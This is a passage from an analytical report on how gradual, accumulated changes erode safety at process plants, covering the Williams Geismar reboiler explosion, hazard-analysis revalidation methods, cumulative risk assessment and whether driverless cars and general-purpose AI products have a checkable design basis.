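| Retrofit | The PHA has gaps, such as a missing mode of operation or no treatment of human error | Fills the gaps, then updates |
| Redo | The team or method was wrong in a way that nobody can correct afterwards | Starts again from current drawings and procedures |

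Their checklist for the previous study covers the leader's competence, the team's make-up, the method and the documentation. One "no", or sometimes two, means the study probably needs to be redone. These items all concern the quality of the old study, but a plant with an excellent PHA could still have changed too much since the study for a revision to make sense.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) is an industry-funded part of AIChE. Its *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) bases the choice between updating and redoing a process hazard analysis (PHA) on whether the requirements have changed significantly, whether the previous PHA is deficient or unacceptable, and whether there have been too many changes or significant revelations in operating experience. The team should also consider how long ago the last redo was, and it can redo some parts of a study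 while updating others. Three changes that all affect one relief valve may justify redoing the analysis for that part of the plant, while 30 unrelated changes may not.

Some companies try to avoid the five-year backlog by updating the PHA at the end of every MOC review, or once a month. Bridges and colleagues call this an evergreen PHA and estimate that revalidating it takes about a tenth of the work of the first study, compared with two-thirds for an ordinary revalidation. The five-year revalidation team can then concentrate on unrecorded changes and on how changes combine. But each small review starts from a baseline that already includes the last change, so ten successive increases of 5% could each pass without anyone reviewing the total until that team meets. Bridges and colleagues think only companies with mature systems and little staff turnover can manage an evergreen PHA.

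An update is attractive partly because it is quicker. *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs*, a conference talk, warns that the expectation of speed creates pressure, and calls it a misconception that a good revalidation can "fix" a bad PHA. A team in a hurry is likely to leave an old entry unchanged unless someone gives it a reason to revise it.

### Williams Geismar: valves that cut off a relief path

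On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger exploded at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries. The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces the accident to valves the company had installed 12 years earlier. In that time people had a chance to find the hazard in an MOC review, a pre-startup review and three PHAs.

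The exchanger was one of two reboilers, A and B, in which hot water boiled liquid propane for a distillation column. In the 1967 design both ran together with open pipes to the column, and a relief valve on top of the column protected them. The reboilers gradually fouled, and cleaning them meant shutting down the column, so early in 2001 Williams fitted valves that let one reboiler run while the other was cleaned and then kept on standby. Closing the valves on a reboiler also cut it off from the relief valve.

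Williams installed the valves during a shutdown that ended on 20 February but did not begin the MOC review until 2 March, when the plant was already running with them. Managers from six departments filled in a checklist, indicating that no valve needed to be locked open, that the existing procedures were adequate and that a PHA was unnecessary. The only applicable procedure was a general one from 1996, which assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes, although in these reboilers it was outside. The pre-startup review, on 1 February, was a form with 21 questions. The reviewers left several blank, including those on hazard analysis, operator training and relief valves, and wrongly answered that all necessary procedures were in place.

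Later that year the first PHA team considered what would happen if someone closed the new valves at the wrong time. It expected a minor process upset and missed the danger of overpressure. It did notice that the valves were missing from the drawing and recommended adding them.

The 2006 team found the hazard and recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler, so that the column's relief valve could protect both. The contractor who led the study wrongly believed that the two reboilers ran at the same time. Because one was on standby, following the recommendation would have meant leaving an idle vessel open to the process and full of propane, which would have been unusual. Staff instead locked open a valve on the running reboiler only, using a car seal, a device that physically holds a valve in position. Nobody did an MOC or pre-startup review for the seal.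 In January 2010, more than three years after the study, the company marked the recommendation "Complete".

In 2008, an outside engineering firm found the same hazard while checking the plant's relief valves. Its engineer emailed Williams that the reboilers were unprotected and suggested two fixes, car seals or separate relief valves. Williams created no new action item because it thought the 2006 recommendation would deal with the problem.

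The 2011 PHA team relied on the company's tracking system, and nobody checked the equipment. The team listed car seals on both reboilers as safeguards and rated overpressure "improbable". Since the drawing did not show the seals, the team recommended adding them to it. In May 2012 the employee who kept the engineering records saw from the list of seals that only the running reboiler was supposed to have one, and added a note saying so, which made the drawing match the plant. Managers closed that recommendation too, while the standby reboiler still had no protection.

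Reboiler B had been on standby since February 2012, supposedly filled with nitrogen. Over the next 16 months propane got in, perhaps through a leaking valve or one that somebody opened by mistake. On the morning of the accident, a supervisor investigating a drop in the water flow probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B. The propane expanded but had no outlet. About three minutes later the vessel, rated for 300 psi (21 bar), burst at no less than 674 psi (46 bar).

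### Why three hazard analyses were not enough

The 2006 team and the 2008 engineer reached the same conclusion separately, but Williams relied on a single action to address both findings. When staff carried out that action incorrectly, neither finding was addressed, much as one faulty sensor can disable two safeguards. If Williams had opened a second action in 2008, whoever closed it would have had another reason to look at the reboilers.

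The company checked whether someone had fitted a seal, but the recommendation was meant to give each reboiler a path to a relief valve. A better test for closing it would have been to list every state a reboiler could be in (running, on standby, or empty and isolated for cleaning) and identify the open relief path in each. This would have shown that a reboiler on standby had no open relief path, and it would have exposed the contractor's mistake about how the reboilers ran.

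In its letter, OSHA expects the team to determine that the company has implemented earlier recommendations. The 2011 team seems to have fallen short of this. A database entry is weak evidence of implementation. A visit to the unit would have been much better evidence, and even a short one would have shown that Reboiler B had no seal.

CSB quotes generic CCPS figures that a relief valve fails on 1 demand in 100 and a car seal on 1 in 10. Suppose that once in 20 years somebody heats a reboiler full of propane while its valves should be open but may not be. The reboiler would burst once in 2,000 years if it had its own relief valve, once in 200 years if it had a car seal, and once in 20 years if it had neither. The 2011 team thought it was assessing a reboiler with a car seal, but Reboiler B had neither safeguard. CSB considered "improbable" too optimistic even for a reboiler with a car seal.

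The Geismar plant could also have learned from an accident at a Goodyear plant in Houston in 2008, three years before Geismar's last PHA. A heat exchanger burst and killed one person, again because someone heated it while it had no open path to its relief device.

The Williams case is stronger evidence of weak revalidation than of accumulated change. Most of the danger came from one modification, and the 2006 team could have found it without knowing about any other change. Ten small changes that each use up a little of the same relief capacity would be harder to find, because no single entry in the PHA would look wrong.

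After the accident, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler. Reviewers now meet to discuss each MOC instead of passing a folder from desk to desk. Closing a PHA recommendation now requires a link to the MOC and pre-startup documents. The company also began checking drawings against the plant before each PHA, though in 2016 the CSB noted that it had no written procedure for this.

### Delta HAZOP

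Even a careful team may find less each time it repeats the same study. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) says that significant findings can be expected to decline after two or three rounds. It quotes a 2019 paper in which Kenny writes that the number of medium and higher risks that teams discover "substantially decreases during each subsequent HAZOP". Kenny considers this a natural result of applying a thorough method well.

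The decline in findings may mean that the plant has few hazards left, or that the team keeps asking questions that do not reveal the remaining ones. The count of findings is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a plant starts with 100 significant hazards that a HAZOP can detect, and each study finds 70% of those still there. Three studies will find 70, 21 and about 6. If creeping change also adds ten hazards between one study and the next, of a kind the usual questions do not reveal, 20 of these will exist by the third study, even though findings will have fallen by more than 90%.

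The guidance proposes a Delta HAZOP, a revalidation in which the team drops the usual guide words and looks for differences between the plant and the assumptions of the last study. Before the meeting, staff collect operating data, MOC files, incident reports, safeguard test results, staffing levels and changes in how people use nearby buildings. They look for temporary changes that have been extended and changes that bypassed MOC, and they compare current weather at the plant with the weather its designers assumed. The team then lists the subtle changes separately from the MOC list and assesses whether they have weakened a safeguard or created a hazard.

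One example in the guidance is a safety device that was expected in the earlier study to operate no more than once a year but operates once a month. If the device fails on 1 demand in 100, the expected accident frequency is about one in eight years rather than one in 100. A conventional team could easily miss the increase in demand, because the device itself has not changed, is on the drawing and passes its tests.

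A Delta HAZOP depends heavily on good records. The unit must already have had at least one high-quality HAZOP based on operating experience, and no significant incident or near miss since then. Under the guidance, a Delta HAZOP may not be suitable if spot checks find changes that are missing from the drawings. These conditions make sense, but they tend to exclude plants with weak MOC systems, which probably have the most unreviewed changes.

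It is uncertain whether a Delta HAZOP would have prevented the reboiler accident at Williams. Under the guidance, teams study accidents on similar units elsewhere, which could have led them to the one at Goodyear. But when they review earlier recommendations, the checklist item is to confirm that each one has reached the relevant documents, such as current drawings. By mid-2012 the Geismar drawing mentioned a car seal, but only for the running reboiler, while the recommendation covered both. A careful reader would have noticed the difference, but a hurried one might have ticked the box.

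The working group that wrote the guidance claims only that a Delta HAZOP "has the potential to uncover higher risk levels" than a redo. Paul Kenny of ExxonMobil, whose paper is the basis for the method, also sponsored the group. A fair test would give the same units to two separate teams, one doing a redo and the other a Delta HAZOP, and compare the serious hazards that each found and the other missed. In Chemical Processing's podcast *Revalidating Process Hazard Analysis*, Trish Kerin says that Delta HAZOP workshops are shorter but need more data in preparation, and suggests that AI could help sort through the data for trends.

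### Independence and outside audits

The American rule lets the people who did the last PHA revalidate it and does not require anyone from outside the company. Returning members know the plant, but they are judging their own earlier decisions. Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee an accurate analysis. In the Williams case, the contractor who led the 2006 study misunderstood how the reboilers ran, while the outside engineer in 2008 described the hazard exactly. The engineer was checking each vessel's overpressure protection, a task that did not depend on earlier conclusions.

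Outside auditors can also check the management system, including whether the company revalidates its PHAs properly and closes the recommendations. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's current Risk Management Program rule, a company must use a third party for its next compliance audit after one reportable accidental release. In 2026, the agency proposed either abolishing this requirement or limiting it to plants with two reportable releases in five years. Under the second option, the agency would collect data on the audits and end the requirement after ten years.

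The agency says it wants to avoid duplication, bring the rule back into line with OSHA's, and remove burdens where no specific data show that the current standards reduce accidental releases (quoted in CSB, 2026). CSB objected to both alternatives in a letter of 5 May, arguing that the two rules are not duplicates because OSHA's protects only workers. It also argued that if the agency removes requirements before companies have fully implemented them, nobody will be able to measure whether they work. The agency had not issued a final rule by August.

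The CSB's main example is Honeywell's plant, also in Geismar. In October 2021, a release of toxic hydrogen fluoride killed an employee. In January 2023, a reboiler exploded and released more than 800 pounds (360 kg) of hydrogen fluoride and 1,600 pounds (730 kg) of chlorine. In June 2024, another hydrogen fluoride release seriously injured a contract worker. Honeywell had conducted its own audits of the plant in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023.

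| Rule | When Honeywell would have needed a third-party audit |
|---|---|
| Current requirement | 2023, because of the 2021 release |
| Only after two releases in five years | 2026, because of the releases in 2021 and 2023 |
| No requirement | Never |

CSB concedes that an outside audit in 2023 might have come too late to prevent that year's explosion, but thinks it could have prevented the 2024 accident. This is plausible but unproven, because the auditors would have had to find the relevant weakness and Honeywell would have had to correct it within months. Williams had a correct outside warning for five years, and its reboiler still exploded. The Honeywell example is more convincing as an argument about timing, because an audit triggered by a second release cannot prevent that release, and at Honeywell it would not have prevented the third either.

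The agency is right that evidence on outside audits is thin, but the data it proposes to collect could easily mislead. Suppose every plant has releases at random, on average once in ten years. Plants that have two or more within five years will average about 2.2 in that period and 0.5 in the next five. Releases at these plants would fall by 77% even if the audits had no effect. To measure the effect of the audits, the agency would need to compare these plants with similar ones that had the same record but no outside audit.

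## Reviews that look for accumulated change directly

A team revalidating a hazard analysis has to cover the whole process, so accumulated change is only one of its concerns. Two other kinds of review focus on it. Creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) is a workshop in which people look for changes that nobody has assessed. Cumulative risk assessment starts with safeguards the company already knows are impaired and estimates how much protection has been lost in total.

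### A one-day workshop

The Health and Safety Laboratory developed CCHAZID for the Energy Institute, a professional body, after the KP4 inspections. CCHAZID follows the format of an ordinary hazard identification (HAZID) study, in which a team works through a list of keywords and discusses the hazards each one brings to mind.

The company first chooses what to review, which can be a whole site, a section of plant, one piece of equipment or a single safeguard, and then assembles a team. Goff and Holroyd recommend process safety, mechanical and control engineers, managers who know the plans for the site, and operators and maintenance workers who know how it actually runs. The chair should be somewhat independent, for example someone from another part of the company. A fitter may have to describe a shortcut in front of the site manager, so the chair also sets ground rules on confidentiality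 and makes clear that nobody will suffer for raising an awkward subject.

At the workshop, the chair explains what creeping change is and takes the team through keywords and open questions on four themes: equipment and infrastructure, the process, the workforce and organisation, and ageing. When someone recalls a change, the team discusses what problems it could cause and which safeguards would help. A scribe records the discussion, along with any action, the person responsible, a completion date and a priority. Specialists carry out the actions afterwards.

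CCHAZID is a screening tool meant to show where a company should look more closely. The team mostly asks what has changed and whether anyone has dealt with it, so the method is much faster than a HAZOP. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017), one day is usually enough, whereas updating a HAZOP typically takes several days or weeks. The Institute wants companies to use CCHAZID alongside conventional studies, and suggests an extra workshop if changes are piling up, problems are developing or an incident investigation raises concerns.

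### Three pilots at Centrica

The developers tried the method at three sites belonging to the energy company Centrica:

| Site | What the team studied | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station, simple and little changed | The whole site, then its steam dump | Half a day each |
| Onshore gas terminal, complicated and much changed | One module, for separation and methanol | One day |
| Offshore gas storage facility, moderately complicated | The whole site | One day |

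The steam dump at the power station was ageing and had begun to cause problems because the station now used it more often than its designers had intended. This is a clear case of creeping change, since the equipment was operating outside its design basis even though no one had modified it. Other findings were organisational: one study had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post, a new design had received no input from human factors specialists, and the company needed better succession planning. These are real weaknesses, but it is less obvious which safeguard each one affected.

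The terminal had recently updated its HAZOP. The team there found fewer problems than the others did, but it still found some, including side effects of changes staff had made to solve earlier problems. This suggests that CCHAZID can be useful even after a recent HAZOP. However, the evidence comes from only one module at one site, and the developers did not report how serious the extra problems were.

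Discussion was most useful when it covered something large enough to have accumulated many changes, such as a whole site or a large section of plant. For a single piece of equipment, Goff and Holroyd recommend starting with the whole organisation and then narrowing the discussion.

In the first two pilots, the teams also scored some problems for frequency and consequence and multiplied the scores. The developers dropped this because it added little. A team can estimate how often a pump will leak, but it has no sensible way to estimate how often an out-of-date drawing will hurt someone.

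The offshore pilot also showed that the result depends heavily on who attends. Operations and maintenance staff could not leave the installation for the workshop. One offshore superintendent joined for the afternoon and contributed a great deal of front-line knowledge that the morning's discussion had lacked.

### E.ON's version

HSE and the energy company E.ON later adapted the method for a portfolio that includes many small, scattered power and heat sites. Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025) describe a trial at one site in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*. E.ON chose the site by considering the number of modifications and incidents at each site, the hazards there, and where local managers suspected gradual change.

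Because one team often runs several of these sites, E.ON wrote two templates. The organisational one covers matters such as contractors, training and changes in people's responsibilities, which may affect many sites at once. The site template covers equipment, leaks, alarms, inspections and ageing. Together they contain 36 prompts, so a team that went through both in a seven-hour day would have less than 12 minutes per prompt. In that time the team could discover that leaks are increasing, but could seldom find out why.

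E.ON also brought back a simple form of ranking. The team rates each change as high, medium or low in its likelihood of contributing to harm, and the company uses these ratings to decide which actions to take first.

The team looks back five years, a period that E.ON thought people could remember reliably and over which few staff would have left. The company plans to repeat the review every five years. It may also ask managers at high-risk sites to fill in a questionnaire each year, to show whether a site needs a review sooner. If the reviews take place on time, they will cover every year, but no team will look at more than five years of change. At Chevron's Richmond refinery, a five-year review would, on average, have covered a rise of about 11% in the sulphur in the crude, a small part of the full rise.

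### The changes E.ON does not discuss

When someone in the workshop mentions a change, the team asks how the company managed it. If the change went through MOC, the team moves on, assuming the review dealt with the risk. E.ON relies on this assumption because it periodically audits its MOC process in every part of the business.

In the trial, this rule led the team to a heat detector that staff had moved without using MOC. The detector was part of a fire system and kept giving false trips because it was close to a hot boiler, so staff moved it further away on the manufacturer's advice. The team realised that it might now miss a real fire, ranked the risk to people as high, and asked for an independent assessment of the new position. The team spent no further time on an upgraded bund, a wall that contains spills, because that change had been through MOC.

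The rule saves time, but it limits the workshop mainly to unreviewed changes and largely leaves out accumulated approved ones. The audits do not make up for this, because each of the four reviews in the earlier example of doublings could have passed an audit. The Energy Institute's guidance uses a broader definition of creeping change that includes numerous or overlapping MOCs, especially where nobody is sure how they interact.

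E.ON does not apply the rule absolutely. Its site template includes questions about whether there have been many changes and whether they are concentrated in one system. At the trial site, staff had made many changes to a waste heat boiler. All had been through MOC, but the team still recommended revalidating the boiler's HAZOP to include them. This is a sensible use of a screening tool, because the team identified the accumulation and referred it to a more detailed study.

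The question works when the changes cluster on one piece of equipment. The team would probably miss a pair like the larger pump and the nitrogen-pressurised tank, unless it also had a list of approved changes sorted by the limit each one affects.

### Mapping open deviations to one accident

Cumulative risk assessment begins with a list of deviations. Under OEUK's *Cumulative Risk Guidelines* (published in 2016, when the trade association was called Oil and Gas UK), a deviation exists when equipment, a procedure or a person cannot function as effectively as intended. Examples include degraded safety-critical equipment and overdue maintenance. The company should already be managing each deviation separately, for instance through an operational risk assessment (ORA), but this may not control the risk of many deviations acting together.

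*Evaluation, Visualization and Monitoring of Cumulative Risk Exposure* (Olusanya, Adeyemi and Olusanya, 2021) summarises the procedure. The company decides which system to assess and lists the deviations that might affect it. If the list is long, the company filters it. It then groups the deviations that interact and assesses each group. Finally, the people responsible decide together whether the risk is acceptable and what else to do. They can use expert judgement, a scoring system or a full calculation, though most cases do not need the calculation.

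Staff can group deviations with a bowtie diagram. The accident, such as a gas leak, goes in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Each line from a cause to the accident, or from the accident to a consequence, passes through the safeguards that should interrupt it. Staff mark every impaired safeguard on every line where it appears.

Suppose an offshore platform has four open deviations, each with its own approved ORA:

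| Open deviation | Temporary measure | Gas fire at the compressor | Oil fire at the separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gas detectors are out of service | Outside operator patrols with a portable detector | Affected | Not affected |
| A shutdown valve closes too slowly | Outside operator stands by a hand valve | Affected | Not affected |
| The fire pump does not start automatically | Outside operator starts it by hand | Affected | Affected |
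| The separator's level alarm is faulty | Control room checks the level every 15 minutes | Not affected | Affected |

Three of the four deviations weaken protection against the same gas fire. The map also shows that all three temporary measures rely on one operator, who cannot be on patrol, beside the valve and at the pump at once. Each plan would seem reasonable to someone reading the ORAs separately. If the crew can repair only one item this week, the fire pump is a good candidate because it protects against both fires.

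Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, addresses a similar problem in plans that companies write in advance. According to NOPSEMA's *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025), a company must reassess the extra controls in such a plan when it puts them into effect, to account for the cumulative risk if more than one critical control is impaired. For example, a plan to post an operator beside a valve may have been sound when the company wrote it, with every other safeguard working, but may no longer be sound if another safeguard is impaired.

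These maps also leave out a large group of changes, permanent modifications that work as intended. Such modifications are not deviations, so the larger pump would not appear. A company that used both E.ON's workshop and a map of impaired safeguards could still overlook a series of approved, permanent changes, and would depend on its five-year revalidation to find them.

### Colours, scores and probabilities

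Companies have tried several ways to summarise a map. The gas producer BG Group, for example, combined data from work permits and maintenance records into a traffic-light display for each installation. Olusanya and colleagues object that the display covers mainly hardware and does not follow all the paths to an accident. Two amber safeguards look the same on the display whether they protect against different accidents or are the last two defences against the same one.

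Their own software scores each scenario instead. It multiplies each safeguard's condition by a weight for its type, adds up the results and compares the total with what it would be if everything worked. If the total has fallen by 40% or more, staff should repair something or add a temporary measure. Adding the scores can understate the danger, because the failure probabilities of independent safeguards multiply. Suppose five independent safeguards have equal weight and each normally fails one time in ten. If one stops working completely, the score falls by only 20%, so the software raises no alarm, but accidents become ten times as likely. If a second also stops working, the score reaches the threshold, but accidents are then 100 times as likely as they were originally.

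A calculation avoids this problem, though it can go wrong in other ways. Taha (2021), in *Cumulative Risk Model of Safety Barriers*, assessed an Egyptian gas plant that in 2017 was almost two years late for its maintenance shutdown. The plant had supplied about 40% of the demand on the national gas grid, so there was strong pressure to keep it running. One scenario was a burst slug catcher, the large vessel that receives gas and surges of liquid from the offshore pipeline. Three layers protected it from excess pressure:

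| Layer | Chance of failure with yearly tests | Chance of failure with tests every two years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control system | 16.2% | 22.4% | 1.4 times |
| Automatic high-pressure trip | 0.93% | 1.88% | 2 times |
| Relief valves | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| All three together | 0.0075% | 0.042% | 5.6 times |

No layer became more than about twice as likely to fail, but the expected frequency of a leak rose from one in 133,000 years to one in 24,000. The risk to individual workers was still within the company's limits. The expected frequency of a fire from this leak exceeded the company's target for a single event, but Taha's quantitative assessment found the overall risk tolerable. A qualitative assessment of the same plant, based on judgement and a risk matrix, found the risk unacceptable and called for an immediate shutdown. Taha sided with the qualitative assessment.

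The two probably disagreed partly because the calculation left out a known fault. It used published failure rates and allowed for late tests, but the emergency shutdown valve that the trip was supposed to close was already leaking. Taha writes that the valve could not stop the flow from the wells in an emergency. If the trip therefore gave no protection at all, its chance of failure was 100%. The figures in the table imply that dangerous pressure arises about once in ten years, so the frequency of a leak becomes

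0.1 × 0.224 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.00224 a year

or about one in 450 years. This is a worst case, because a leaking valve may still hold back most of the gas. Even so, one fault that the plant already knew about could matter far more than all the late tests put together.

### Few companies seem to add up the risk

HSE has advised offshore companies to consider the consequences together when one safeguard has more than one ORA. It accepts that assessing the overall risk is difficult, but expects companies to have some system for doing so. The consultants Jamieson and Yasinskiy (2023), in *Revealing weak signals of potential major accidents in the North Sea*, analysed 147 letters that HSE had sent to 56 offshore operators after inspections. A recurring finding was that companies had no criteria for when to assess cumulative risk, how to do it or who should approve the result. The consultants do not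 say how many letters raised this, so the analysis does not show how common the problem is.

The problem apparently persists. In *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry* (Stanley, 2026), Ian Stanley, a Shell engineer writing in a personal capacity, reports that independent specialists' checks of safety-critical equipment on British installations do not currently consider the cumulative risk across a barrier. A barrier is a group of safeguards that together perform one function. The checks establish whether each item meets its standard on the day. A typical installation lists around 9,000 such items, so if 1% were impaired at the same time, somebody would have to work out how 90 deviations interact.

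### What the trials can prove

The Centrica pilots and E.ON's trial are good evidence that a workshop can find overlooked problems. The heat detector is the best example, because the team identified a specific safeguard that might no longer work and asked someone to check it. But the developers ran the trials, at four sites in all, and E.ON's appears to be the only published use of CCHAZID since the original pilots. Neither trial used a comparison group or tracked whether the sites had fewer accidents afterward. No study has turned up that did either for the cumulative risk methods.

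Olusanya and colleagues come closest to using accident data. They scored three past accidents from the investigation reports, including the one at Tesoro's Anacortes refinery, and in each case at least one scenario exceeded their 40% threshold. They conclude that the software would have given early warning. However, they already knew which safeguards had failed, because investigators had spent months finding out. Staff at Anacortes did not know that hydrogen was damaging the heat exchanger, so they could not have entered the damage into the software. The test also included no plants that had avoided an accident. If half of all ordinary plants also exceed the threshold, managers will soon learn to ignore its warnings.

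Accident counts would be a slow way to test these reviews. If a site has a major accident once in 1,000 years, 100 sites can expect one in ten years, which is too few to show whether reviews had halved the rate. Researchers could instead count impaired safeguards, which are more common. Since E.ON cannot review all its sites at once, it could choose the order at random. After two years, inspectors could visit both reviewed and unreviewed sites and compare the number of impaired safeguards. E.ON's present policy of starting where it expects the most trouble is sensible for safety, but it would bias the comparison because the reviewed sites would have been worse to begin with.

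## Whether an AI product has a design basis

Most of the reviews described so far compare a plant with something engineers wrote down earlier, such as the pressure rating of a pipe. AI products also change, often in small steps. A developer may release a new version of the model (the trained program that produces the output), connect it to another tool, or let it work longer before it has to ask permission. To judge the sum of such changes, a reviewer needs something like a design basis for the product. It would have to supply:

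- the conditions of use
- limits that someone can check
- assumptions about the safeguards
- evidence that the system is safe within those limits

In the earlier pump example, the conditions include the solvent and its temperature, the limit is the outlet pipe's rating, and the evidence is the calculation behind that rating. The assumption about safeguards is that the pump is too weak to exceed the rating. This assumption is the easiest to lose, and a reviewer who doesn't know it may not realise that a stronger pump removes a safeguard.

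### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have something close to a design basis. A car's operational design domain, or operating domain, is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which its designers intend it to drive itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which of these cars may use public roads. Its current rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April, cover all four requirements:

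| Requirement | What the manufacturer of an ordinary driverless car must provide |
|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The operating domain, and any conditions, such as fog or construction zones, in which the car can't drive itself reliably |
| Checkable limits | Certification that the car's design prevents it from driving itself outside the domain |
| Assumptions about safeguards | How the car reacts when it leaves the domain, and what protects it if it loses contact with remote staff |
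| Evidence | A safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe in a given setting) and at least 50,000 miles of testing in each phase |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that need approval in advance. They include a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model and the removal of a restricted condition. An increase in maximum speed needs approval if the new speed is more than 15 mph above the one on the approved permit. If the permitted maximum is 50 mph, the manufacturer can raise it to 60 without approval, but a further rise to 70 needs approval because the total increase would be 20 mph. The baseline stays at the last approved figure, whereas under the American nuclear rule it moves with every change.

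Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has expanded its operational design domain in California in steps. At the end of 2022 it covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists three expansions that the DMV approved between January 2024 and November 2025. They added parts of the Los Angeles area, San José, other areas in the north and south of the state, and a new vehicle. These approved changes have accumulated, but anyone can compare the present domain with that of 2022. Under the new rules, an expansion also requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of testing "throughout the intended operational design domain", which on a plain reading means the whole enlarged domain, not just the added part.

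The DMV can also shrink a domain. On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and the company suspended its freeway service. It prepared to return at the end of July, after a recall that updated its software to handle construction and emergency closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In November three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway service was an "imminent hazard" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) and added a freeway restriction to its permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that the Highway 101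 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV could remove freeways and leave the rest of the permit in place because the domain already distinguished between types of road.

Even this design basis has gaps. Manufacturers must certify that they will provide updates at least annually or as needed for safety, but an update to the driving software is not among the seven changes that need prior approval, so the software could change completely under the same permit. Some of the domain's boundaries also move. Engineers can program a car to stay off freeways because freeways are on the map, but a construction closure can appear overnight on a road inside the domain. The car then has to recognise the closure, so the limit depends on the software it is meant to restrict.

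### Documents that accompany general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI includes the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its developers write several kinds of document that might serve as a design basis. The table shows what each normally supplies:

| Document | Conditions of use | Checkable limits | Assumptions about safeguards | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Mostly forbidden uses | Few | No | No |
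| System card | Partly | Test results, but seldom limits | Partly | For the version tested |
| Behavioural specification | Partly | A few firm rules | Partly | No |
| Capability thresholds | No | For a few severe dangers | Partly | Partly |
| Safety case | Yes | If its authors include them | Yes | Yes |

Terms of use are a contract between the developer and the user. A user who breaks them may lose their account, but until then the product usually keeps working. The terms resemble the temperature limit in Grangemouth's operating manual, which operators could ignore because no interlock enforced it. The terms also don't show that the permitted uses are safe.

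A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and known risks. A series of cards can reveal a trend if the developer keeps using the same tests, but a score is a limit only if someone has decided in advance which score would stop a release. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also objects that most AI assessments examine a system's general properties without defining the conditions in which it will operate. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a chat window may behave differently when working through a long task with access to someone's email.

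Behavioural specifications describe how a model should act. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), published in January and used in training, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Under it, the model should prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight. Microsoft's draft code would require its own models to fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Testers could check that requirement by setting tasks that a model can complete only by breaking a rule. In September, however, the draft was not yet used for training.

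A model that follows its specification perfectly could still cause harm, because the specification may omit a danger. Khlaaf uses a driverless car to illustrate the difference between system requirements and safety requirements. One system requirement is that the car must get into the right lane for a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can measure whether a car meets the safety requirement, which applies even when the car is doing exactly what its designers wanted.

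Capability thresholds are levels of ability, for example in helping with cyberattacks, at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. They help with cumulative review because a threshold can stay fixed while successive models move towards it, so a series of small improvements can cross it just as one large improvement can. But a product can become more dangerous while the model's abilities stay the same, if the company gives the product more permissions. The company can usually revise its own thresholds too.

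Safety cases come closest to meeting all four requirements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. As with Nimrod, a safety case can be thorough in form and still miss the danger. The baseline is a further difficulty with AI. Lee and colleagues note that developers often infer that an AI system is safe because it is no worse than an existing human or automated one that nobody formally certified. If the comparison is with the previous version, small declines can add up as the 5% flow increases did, so the safety case also needs a fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of serious errors.

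### The argument that general-purpose AI has no design basis

A sceptic could argue that no document will help, because a general-purpose model has nothing for a design basis to describe. On this view, the model's uses are open-ended, its abilities become known only after training, and nobody can derive its behaviour from a specification.

The best support for the premise about open uses is Khlaaf's argument that general models have so many possible applications that assessing their risk is "intractable" without a defined operating envelope. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms. Dobbe draws on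 what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits to stop developers adding functions, and when problems appear, competition encourages them to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. This is close to creeping change, since each patch deals with one problem and perhaps nobody reassesses the whole system.

The premise about abilities is also largely true. As Lee and colleagues put it, developers discover a model's capabilities after training, when they test it or when people begin to use it. But plant engineers make unwelcome discoveries too, as at Anacortes, where the published curves for hydrogen damage proved unreliable. AI differs mainly in how often this can happen. Batches of steel made to the same specification should have much the same properties, while a new version of a model may be able to do things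 that nobody specified. This is a strong reason to retest the design basis with every version, but it doesn't make a design basis impossible.

The premise about specifications causes the most trouble for the evidence. An engineer can calculate the pressure a pipe will hold from its steel, diameter and thickness. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so no similar calculation predicts its behaviour. The developer has to rely on testing, and tests say little about rare failures. If *n* independent, representative tests produce no harmful action, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

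3 / *n*

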